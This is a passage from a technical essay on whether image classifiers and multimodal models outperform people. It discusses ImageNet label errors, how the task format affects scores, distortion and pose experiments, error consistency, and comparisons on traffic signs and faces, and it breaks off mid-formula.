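As classifiers improve, they miss fewer correctly labelled images, so $f$ falls faster than $c$ and wrongly labelled images make up a larger share of those the filter keeps. On CIFAR-10, where classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled image, the strictest filters in one group kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these had wrong labels. On ImageNet, the label error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images kept halved.

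| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All ImageNet validation images | 11.1% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | 28% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 61% |
| ImageNetV2 images missed by all 66 | 67% |
| ImageNet-Hard, the half taken from ImageNet | 32% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% |

The last two rows are published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed views. After 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, an estimated 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong, less than half the rate Guo found for the images that came from ImageNet.

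ImageNet-A shows that choosing images that a model got wrong doesn't always produce a bad benchmark. Its builders collected web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and then had people select clear pictures of a single object. This human check may explain why only about 10% of the labels are wrong, though that figure rests on one person's labels for 140 images and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The classifier also chose among only 200 classes, and in Guo's tests such filters collected fewer wrong labels than their strictness would predict.

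Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from the benchmark's list. Only 11% were the kind of hard image that benchmark builders want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no classifier recognised. On 71% of all the missed images, at least one classifier named something that ReImageNet's annotators had also found in the picture.

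How much correcting the labels changes a model's score depends on which answers count as correct. The best of Guo's models got 62.5% on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images with the benchmark's own answers, and 70.5% when Guo also accepted the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. But accepting both sets of answers still gives the model credit for repeating wrong labels. When Guo accepted only ReImageNet's classes, and left out images showing none of the 1,000 classes, the score rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained on images where it had been wrongly marked incorrect and lost on images where it had been given credit for repeating a wrong label. The ranking of models changed little, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

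On a benchmark made up of images that models got wrong, incorrect labels would lower a person's score much more than a model's. On the images that all 66 classifiers missed, someone who always named the right object could match the original label at most 39% of the time. Correcting the labels removes that handicap, but the comparison then favours the person, since the images were chosen only because models failed on them.

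Some images remain hard after the labels are checked. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed. These 36 models averaged 22% accuracy. They reached 44% on the 444 of these images that show only the labelled class according to both the ReImageNet and ReaL labels.

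## How the form of the task changes the score

A person who recognises turtles but cannot tell ImageNet's five turtle classes apart is always right about turtle photographs when allowed five guesses. With the same knowledge, the person is right about 20% of the time when giving one answer from the full list of 1,000 classes. On a multiple-choice test with three wrong options, the person scores 100% if the wrong options are a desk, a volcano and a whippet, but 25% if the wrong options are other turtles.

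Models are just as sensitive to the format, and people and models often answer in different formats. In a March 2026 study of multimodal language models, Kisel and colleagues tested the same models on the same images in several formats to measure the effect.

### Four options or a thousand

The study used 625 ImageNet images, one for each class in its partial relabelling. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from four class names, one of which is the image's label. In the full-list format, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and the model has to reply with one of them. In the free-answer format, the model gets no list and names the main object as specifically as it can, and a program then finds the class name closest in meaning.

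The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong options. Kisel and colleagues chose these at random, by how close their names were in meaning to the correct class name, or from the classes that EVA-02, the best supervised classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one. The table gives the top-1 accuracy (%) of GPT-4o and three openly available models against the original labels.

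| | Random options | Similar names | Classes EVA-02 confuses | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

With random options, all four models look almost perfect and only 0.4 points separate them. With the full list, the best and worst are 32 points apart. Choosing wrong options with similar names does not always make a question hard, because the objects themselves can be very different. For "lens cap", this method produces swimming cap, bottle cap and shower cap.

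The 99.6% is also higher than a perfect labeller should get. On 88 of the 625 images, the annotators did not find the object that the original label names. GPT-4o's answer differed from the original label on only about two images, so it must have given a wrong label on nearly all of the 88. The other options were no better, because they never included a class that the annotators had found in the picture. A careful person would probably have picked the same answers by elimination.

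Kisel and colleagues use these results to explain a disagreement in earlier work. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported that multimodal language models labelled images far worse than CLIP, an early image-text model, while Liu and colleagues, who mostly used multiple choice, reported that newer ones matched or beat it.

### Answers that are not on the list

A model sometimes gives an answer that is not on the list of class names, even when its prompt includes the full list. Across all 31,250 relabelled images, such answers made up 0.9% of InternVL3.5's responses, 5.3% of GPT-4o's, 10.5% of Qwen3-VL's and 26.8% of LLaVA-OneVision's. About a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers were fragments of a class name, and another 6% amounted to "I don't know".

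A scoring program that accepts only exact class names counts all of these answers as errors, even reasonable ones such as "Brooklyn bridge", which Qwen3-VL gave for a picture of a suspension bridge. Kisel and colleagues therefore used a text encoder, a network that turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to replace each off-list answer with the class name whose numbers were closest. Among images that show a listed class, this gave a correct class for about 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers and 23% of GPT-4o's.

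The next table shows the effect on top-1 accuracy against the original labels, for all 31,250 images.

| | Full list, exact names only | Full list, other answers mapped | Free answer, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

InternVL3.5 ranks second of the four models by exact names but last on free answers, and GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. Two of the models do better without the list of 1,000 class names in the prompt, perhaps because a list that long is hard for them to use.

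The choice of text encoder also affects the score. Qwen3-VL's free answers scored 57.7% with one encoder and 68.7% with another that also placed each phrase in several stock sentences. The answers were identical, so the 11-point difference came entirely from the scoring. Kisel and colleagues used the encoder that worked best for each model on these images, which slightly inflates the free-answer scores.

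Some easily overlooked details had effects just as large. When the researchers sent images in batches of ten, with only one class in each batch, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models often gave every picture in a batch the same label. When they asked for a class's number instead of its name, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 42.6% to 7.7%.

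Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because technical problems with OpenAI's service kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably. Newer models are more accurate, and some of these gaps may have narrowed, but their scores still depend on the format of the task.

### Cropped objects and readable text

Volkov and colleagues used the boxes drawn by ReImageNet's annotators to test models on single objects. They cut out 96,051 tight crops, which covered a third of the original picture on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, which covered 82% of the picture, by stretching each box as far as possible without touching another.

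| | Whole image | All tight crops | Tight crop of the largest object | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 58.0 | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.0 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 65.8 |

EVA-02 leads Google's Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, by 16 points on whole images but trails it slightly on tight crops. Volkov and colleagues suggest that cropping hurts supervised classifiers more because they train on full images, which rarely show small objects without their surroundings.

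Crops are also a stricter test, because a model has to name each object, including those only a few dozen pixels wide, while on a whole image it can pass by naming any one of several. When only the largest object is scored, which avoids most of the trouble with tiny objects, EVA-02 loses 10.8 points and Gemma 4 loses 5.6. EVA-02 scores 20 points higher on the expanded crops, which restore much of the background, than on tight crops. But part of that gain may come from easier objects, because the expanded set leaves out boxes that overlap.

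Volkov and colleagues did not test people on the crops. People would probably score lower on them too, since the annotators found they needed the rest of the scene to recognise many small objects.

The annotators also tagged images in which a viewer has to read text to identify the object. On the 284 of these with a single valid label, Qwen3-VL scored 91.6%, compared with 76.0% on all single-label images, and GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, compared with 77.9%. The image-text models gained about 6 to 7 points. EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, fell from 88.8% to 82.0%, but EVA-02, another supervised classifier, gained 3.9 points. With so few images, chance could move each score by 2 to 5 points. Still, a benchmark with many shop signs and product labels would favour models that learned from text and people who can read the language.

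### The same choices for people

Nobody seems to have varied the task format for people as systematically as Kisel and colleagues did for models. The published human tests differ in the number of guesses, the example images, the length of the class list and the time per image all at once, so we can't tell how much any one of these affected the scores.

The class list is probably the most important difference, since forgotten classes caused many of the human errors in 2014. Annotators on the recent relabelling projects could see a model's 20 best guesses for each image, and for ReImageNet they could study a group of classes for as long as they liked before labelling. These conditions help in making an answer key, but the annotators are not independent of the models, so their scores could not serve as a clean human baseline.

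People also differ from programs in ways a test designer cannot remove. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, and that people cannot set aside what they know from outside the task. A long test therefore understates what people can do when fresh, while outside knowledge gives them an advantage the model may lack.

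### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, when they compared adults with infants and animals. Their solution was to distinguish *competence*, which is what a system knows or can do, from *performance*, which is how it behaves on a particular test. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A competent system may still fail a test for a superficial reason. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

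Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, two of which limit one side to match the other. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, for instance by passing images through a model of the eye before giving them to a network. They can also place a machine's limits on people. Zhou and Firestone did this with images that look like meaningless patterns to a person but that networks trained on ImageNet confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose among a few ImageNet labels for these images, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. The networks' answers look less strange given that a network has to pick a label from its list.

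The remaining option is to give people and networks their own versions of the task. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, tried this on a well-known result. Earlier researchers had cropped and shrunk pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. People's accuracy fell by 71 points between the smallest crop they could recognise and the next one down. On the same crops, the networks' accuracy fell by only 14 points, and the researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that networks lack. But they had selected the crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network to select the crops, and the network's accuracy fell by 99 points. Both people and networks have a sharp threshold, but they reach it on different crops.

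The paper's checklist asks researchers to:

- isolate the property they want to study;
- align the conditions for people and machines, and state any differences that remain;
- avoid assuming that a method which solves a task is the only one that can;
- test whether the result holds on other kinds of images;
- watch for their own bias towards human ways of solving the task.

One of the paper's experiments shows why a single high score isn't enough to call a network superhuman. A network learned to tell drawings with a closed outline from drawings with an open one, and scored 99.95%. People scored 88.4% on a different form of the task, in which they saw two drawings in succession and had to say which contained the closed outline. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, while people still scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black.

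Even a conclusion reached under fair conditions may not last. Firestone's example of a real difference between people and networks was judging whether two shapes are the same. People learn this from a few examples, but nine networks had stayed at or near chance. Funke and colleagues then took a larger network already trained on ImageNet, and it reached high accuracy after training on 28,000 examples. It still needed far more examples than people do, but the researchers argue that this comparison is unfair too, because adults have had a lifetime of practice at seeing.

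Bias can also favour people. Firestone warns that critics tend to compare an imagined skilled person in good conditions with a machine in bad ones. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buckner calls this habit "anthropofabulation" and argues that researchers examine machine scores much more sceptically than the human scores beside them. The history of the 5.1% baseline supports that argument.

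### Comparing people and models as they really work

There is a serious argument against testing people and models under the same conditions. A photo archive that needs labels would let its staff look things up and let a model use its tools. A test that banned web searches, which ReImageNet's annotators used for difficult species, would measure labelling under a restriction that employers don't impose.

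In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring abilities by giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. But they consider it critical to test a system in the actual workflow before deployment. They also recommend evaluating a model together with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the software around the model, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

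A test under working conditions is better for deciding who should label a collection of images, provided that it also measures time and cost. Its result may no longer hold after the next software update, and it cannot show whether the model recognised the object or found the answer elsewhere. Testing whether networks see better than people requires matched conditions for both. The ImageNet comparisons of 2014 and 2015 fall between these two kinds of test, because the person worked under the network's rules but had far fewer examples to learn from.

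### What a comparison has to state

Reports rarely give enough detail for a reader to judge how the form of the task affected the scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for the people and only one states their screen resolution. Other fields have stricter rules, at least on paper. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people, the uncertainty of their score, the conditions they worked under and any important differences from the AI's test.

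For image labelling, "better than humans" has a definite meaning only if the report also states:

- who the people were and how long they had studied the class list;
- whether each side answered from the full list, from a few options or in its own words, and with how many guesses;
- how the researchers chose any wrong options;
- what each side could consult, such as example images, websites or other software;
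- how long people had for each image, and whether images came in random order;
- where the images came from, and whether they were whole or cropped;
- which answers counted as correct, and how free answers became class names.

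## Perception experiments with distorted, unusual and briefly shown images

Vision scientists set most of these conditions before an experiment begins. They show people and networks the same distorted or unusual pictures, such as blurred photographs or a chair lying on its back, and ask them to choose from a few everyday categories. Participants don't have to recognise a Norfolk terrier or remember that "space bar" is an option, so unfamiliar classes don't lower their scores.

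Experiments with altered images can show which changes cause people or networks to mislabel a picture, because the altered picture otherwise matches the original. They cannot show who labels ordinary photographs better, because they use so few categories that ordinary photographs are too easy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) included ordinary photographs as a baseline, and people and networks both labelled about 96% of them correctly.

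### Twelve distortions in 2018

*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) found that networks matched or outperformed people on good-quality photographs but did much worse than people on blurred or noisy ones. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested twelve kinds of distortion.

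Their observers sat in a dark booth and saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The researchers used the noise to cut short the brain's processing of the picture, because a standard network passes an image through its layers only once. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, and participants gave 82,880 answers across all of them.

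The three networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To turn their output into one of the 16 categories, the researchers added the probabilities for all the classes in each category, such as all the dog breeds, and chose the category with the highest total.

People and networks did about equally well on photographs with no colour or with opposite colours. People were slightly ahead on low-contrast images and far ahead on images that were noisy, blurred or rotated, images with only the fine detail left, and warped images called eidolons. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong noise "bottle".

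Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks directly on distorted images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but this training rarely helped it with other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people much like uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but got only 11–14% right on a type of noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

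The observers had never seen many of these distortions either, but still coped with them. A network's high score on distorted pictures is harder to interpret, because its training set may have included similar pictures.

### Fifty-two models in 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Twelve of the sets used the distortions from 2018. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, which give one object the surface of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The 90 observers, between four and ten per set, gave 85,120 answers. Before starting, they took an eyesight test and practised on 320 undistorted photographs.

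The table shows the average accuracy of some of the models across the 17 sets. The researchers left out the easiest version of each graded distortion, and any version on which people scored below 20%.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% |
| SWSL (larger version) | 940 million | 69.8% |
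| BiT-M (best of six versions) | 14 million | 69.4% |
| SimCLR (largest version) | ImageNet, mostly without labels | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 55.9% |
| AlexNet, from 2012 | ImageNet | 43.4% |

Noisy Student was well ahead of people, whose average was close to CLIP's and below ViT-L's. The biggest gains came from more training images, and new training objectives mattered less. For example, SimCLR learns mainly without labels, but a network trained with labels did as well when trained on SimCLR's altered images.

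The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, rotation and eidolons, on which people had been far ahead in 2018. People were still better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur. Sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings lack most of an object's colour and texture. Cue-conflict images have misleading texture, and an answer counts as correct if it names the shape. Two years later, in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed these results and noted that none of the networks came close to people on blurred images.

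The people in these tests saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that people might do better with more time, so the result shows only that the best models had overtaken people who saw the images that briefly.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the pictures were to the models. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of the exact distortions, but likely to have seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than other models had. As training sets grow to cover much of the web, fewer alterations will be new to a model, so researchers have designed tests, such as *LAION-C* (2025), for models trained on web-scale collections. Since the biggest help in 2021 was more training data, that year's scores probably understate how well 2026 models can label the same images.

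### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two labellers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. *Error consistency* measures whether they fail on the same ones more often than chance would predict. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate labellers will agree on most images by chance, so the measure also needs the agreement expected if their failures were unrelated. For labellers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

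$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

The 2014 ImageNet test provides an example. Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, so they agreed on 92.1%. Their accuracies of 94.9% and 93.2% give an expected agreement of 88.8%, and

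$$\kappa = \frac{0.921 - 0.888}{1 - 0.888} \approx 0.30.$$

If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared about five instead of 30.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that $\kappa$ can be read as a rate of copying. If two labellers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of the images and is independent on the rest, $\kappa$ is that share. Karpathy and GoogLeNet were nearly equal in accuracy, so they behaved roughly as if one had copied the other on 30% of the images. Real labellers don't copy each other, but their errors can overlap because some images are hard for everyone, and because anyone who correctly recognises a mislabelled object is marked wrong.

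The same calculation gives 0.23 for the two human annotators of 2014, on the 204 images they both labeled. The approximate 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.39 for Karpathy and GoogLeNet, and about 0.03 to 0.43 for the two people. These intervals overlap, so the results do not show that Karpathy's errors were more like GoogLeNet's than his colleague's.

Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 cue-conflict images and ten observers in their 2020 study. The table gives the average error consistency on these images.

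| Pair of labellers | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system, and its builders had described it as the best current model of that system. It made nearly the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50, and these hardly resembled people's errors.

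A likely reason is that the networks learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. In the 2021 study, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 on sketches with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same images. Its error consistency was only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on painting-style versions of those images.

Across all 17 sets in 2021, CLIP's failures were the most like people's, with a $\kappa$ of 0.281, while Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had 0.169. But those averages also reflect differences in accuracy, because $\kappa$ cannot be high when one labeller is much more accurate than the other. If one gets 95% right and the other 70%, they must disagree on at least 25% of the images, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.22. A model can therefore look less human partly because it makes fewer mistakes. Two people usually have similar accuracies, which allows them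 a higher $\kappa$.

Klein and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty of the 2021 results by repeatedly resampling the images. The main finding held, with people's failures still resembling each other's more than they resembled any model's. The models stayed in much the same order, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbours', so the data cannot separate models with similar scores. For future experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 images per labeller and a difficulty at which people get about 75% right. The 2014 test used enough images but was much easier than they recommend.

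### Objects in unusual poses

The alterations so far change only the flat picture. A more demanding change is to turn the object itself, so that a viewer sees a violin end-on or a lawnmower from below. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background.

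The researchers rendered each object in 180 random rotations and ran the images through an EfficientNet, the most robust network in an earlier comparison of 37. For each object, they chose one upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet had recognised and, where there was one, a rotated view that it had misclassified. That made 147 images, 96 of them rotated. For each image, the viewer chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated plausible, so guessing would score 50%.

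Twelve of the 24 observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other 12 for 150 milliseconds, and a flickering checkerboard followed each image. All 24 then saw the same images again with no time limit, and took two seconds per image on average. The comparison excluded EfficientNet because its mistakes had influenced the test's design.

| Labeller | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
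| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five supervised classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SigLIP (image-text model) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points on rotated objects, and the best classifier, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, scored only 70.1%. When images were shown for 40 milliseconds, people did no better than the classifiers.

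The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had failed on. Funke and colleagues had already shown how much this kind of selection can distort a comparison. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also reported results for the rotated images that EfficientNet had got right. On those, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and the best reached 82%, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect, so selection explains only part of the gap.

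People who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the classifiers but made mistakes on different images. The classifiers labeled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognized it from its overall shape. A jellyfish seen for 40 milliseconds looked like a lampshade to many people, but the classifiers identified it correctly, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body.

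In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 2.3% of the rotated images wrong, close to the 1.1% for people with unlimited time. The study does not establish why it did so much better than GPT-4o and Claude. The language models may have been able to reconsider the picture in light of the two names, as people can, whereas a classifier scores all its classes without knowing which two are the options. Gemini may also have had different training data. All of these models are now at least two generations old, so the failures of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are weak evidence about their successors. Gemini's result shows that unusual poses are no longer a general weakness of machines, at least when there are only two names to choose from.

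### ObjectNet and the time people need to look

Computer-made objects on an empty background look very different from everyday photographs. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to real photographs by randomising the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. In most collections these are correlated with the object, so a model can do well by learning, for example, that a teapot usually stands upright on a table.

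ObjectNet has 50,000 images of household objects in 313 classes, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). ImageNet also includes 113 of these classes, which cover 18,574 of ObjectNet's images, so researchers can test ImageNet-trained models on them without retraining. The licence forbids using any of the images to tune a model.

In 2019, models performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. The drop was much smaller on ImageNetV2, which was meant to closely match ImageNet's photographs. The *ObjectNet* result does not compare the models with people.

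Part of the fall may also have come from how the researchers used the models. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that they gave whole cluttered scenes to models designed to name a single object, when they should have cut out the object first. ImageNet also has images with several objects but only one label, but the problem is worse in ObjectNet because its photographs tend to show more objects.

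*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reported that models now performed well even on datasets designed to challenge them with unbiased images, such as ObjectNet, but that people still outperformed them. The team, which included several of ObjectNet's creators, suspected that the benchmarks did not show this gap because nobody knew how difficult their images were.

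Their solution was to measure an image's difficulty by how long a person needs to look at it. An image flashes on a screen, and the viewer names the object. The image's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest flash that lets people recognise the object. The Decoder reported that the team used images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, with flashes from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. They found that the collections often contain pictures of objects so clear that people and machines both recognise them easily.

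If people recognise most of a benchmark's images at a glance, a model's average score can come close to theirs even if it fails on the few images that people need several seconds to work out. In the pose experiment, people got about 30% of the rotated objects wrong when they saw them for 40 milliseconds, but only about 1% with unlimited time. The distortion studies allowed 200 milliseconds, so they did not measure how well people do with a longer look, which someone labelling photographs for a dataset normally has.

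### Abstract shapes and scattered cues in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have found that multimodal language models trail people most on pictures that lack the usual appearance of familiar objects. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could recognise shapes and textures cut from real photographs and placed in artificial scenes. The models did much better on shapes of recognisable kinds of object than on abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. The models did at least as well with three-dimensional scenes as with flat ones, even though three-dimensional scenes add shadows, perspective and hidden parts. The researchers suggest that training data, which are largely photographs of real scenes, matter more than the complexity of the task.

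*GestaltBench* (November 2026) uses 12 families of items to test whether a viewer can combine local cues into a whole figure. Seven people outside the research team each answered 60 questions, mostly in their own words. Three models answered one of the two question sets and were scored the same way.

| Labeller | Correct answers on the same 60 items |
|---|---|
| Two people, average | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 30.0% |
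| GLM-5V-Turbo | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.3% |

The two people averaged 22 more correct answers out of 60 than the best of the three models. That is a large gap to attribute to chance, though two people are a small sample and stronger models were available by then. The gap also varied widely between families of items. In one family the best model got 88% right and people 71%, while in another people got 89% and the best model 18%. Each model scored below 10% in at least half of the families, though not necessarily the same ones, while people averaged at least 37% in every family.

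These images were made to be hard to see, and few photographs in a labelling job resemble them. But they show that good scores on ordinary photographs, and even on rotated objects, do not guarantee good scores on pictures that can only be recognised by their overall arrangement. People had the same advantage on silhouettes and edge drawings in 2021, when the models tested were mostly image classifiers.

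## Tests whose answers are known independently: traffic signs, faces, species and cancer

The researchers who rendered a stretcher from a 3D model knew what the picture showed without looking at it. ImageNet's labels, including the corrected ones, come from people who looked at the same photographs as the labellers being tested, so they are poor evidence that a model is better than those people.

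An independent reference standard avoids this problem because the correct answer comes from something other than people reading the test image. It also removes much of the bias that wrong labels cause. The standard is more independent for some subjects than for others.

| Task | What settles the answer | Where human judgement still enters |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | The sign on the road, filmed as a car approached it | Annotators read the sign from the full video frames |
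| Faces | Who the photographed person was | Only through mistakes in the records |
| Plants | A botanist's identification of the living plant | It is an expert's opinion, though based on the whole plant |
| Breast cancer | A biopsy, or a diagnosis in the following years | Women have a biopsy only if somebody suspects cancer |

An independently known answer can also depend on information that isn't in the image. A photograph of a leaf may not show the flower that distinguishes two species, and a mammogram (breast X-ray) may look normal in a woman who is diagnosed with cancer a year later.

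### Traffic signs

In 2010 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany and cut the road signs out of the video. Their benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes, some only 15 pixels wide. It includes 30 images of each physical sign, and no sign appears in both the training set and the test set. The researchers ran a competition on the benchmark in 2011. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the final scores and two experiments with people.

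In one experiment, 32 people split the 12,630 test images, about 400 each. They saw each image in its original form, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and clicked on one of the 43 classes. In the other, the researchers tested eight people on the same 500 images and had the best one label the whole test set over several sessions.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Errors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
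| Winning group of networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 147 |
| Next-best network | 98.31% | 213 |

The winners, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, combined the predictions of several networks. They wrote in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) that people had made twice as many errors as the networks. The average person did, but the best person made only about one and a half times as many.

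Stallkamp and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.014 for the networks' lead over the best person. Their test treats every image as separate evidence, but the 12,630 images show only 421 signs, with 30 similar views of each. A single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the networks' errors. The lead is therefore less certain than the p-value suggests.

The networks' advantage over the best person came entirely from speed limit signs, which make up a third of the images. The best person made about 70 errors on these, often because the digits were too small to read, and the networks made about 22. On all the other signs, the best person made about 30 errors and the networks about 46. The best person also correctly labelled every image more than 45 pixels across, while the networks did slightly worse on the largest images, which the car's movement often blurs. A driver who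 cannot read a distant sign gets a better view a moment later, so the networks' advantage would matter less on the road.

The benchmark's public leaderboard, run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, lists a later network at 99.71%, or about 37 errors. That also clearly beats the best person, although the leaderboard's only human entry is the 98.84% average. The superhuman result holds for small cropped pictures of German signs from this set of videos, but Stallkamp and colleagues did not test people or networks on signs filmed elsewhere.

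### Faces

Forensic facial examiners compare photographs of faces for courts, and a single comparison can take them days or weeks. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 examiners 20 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They gave the same pairs to four other groups:

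- facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons, for example to find leads for the police;
- super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural ability with faces but no training;
- fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces;
- students, who stood in for the general public.

The students took the test in one sitting. Everyone else had three months and could use software tools.

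The photographs came from a collection of images of 507 people at the University of Notre Dame, so the researchers knew who was in each one. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The team had picked pairs that were difficult for earlier algorithms, students and examiners. None of the four networks in the test had trained on the collection.

Participants rated each pair from +3, strong support for the same person, to −3, strong support for different people, and the networks gave a similarity score. Phillips and colleagues then measured how well the ratings separated the two kinds of pair. If $s_i$ is the rating of same-person pair $i$ and $d_j$ the rating of different-person pair $j$, the score is

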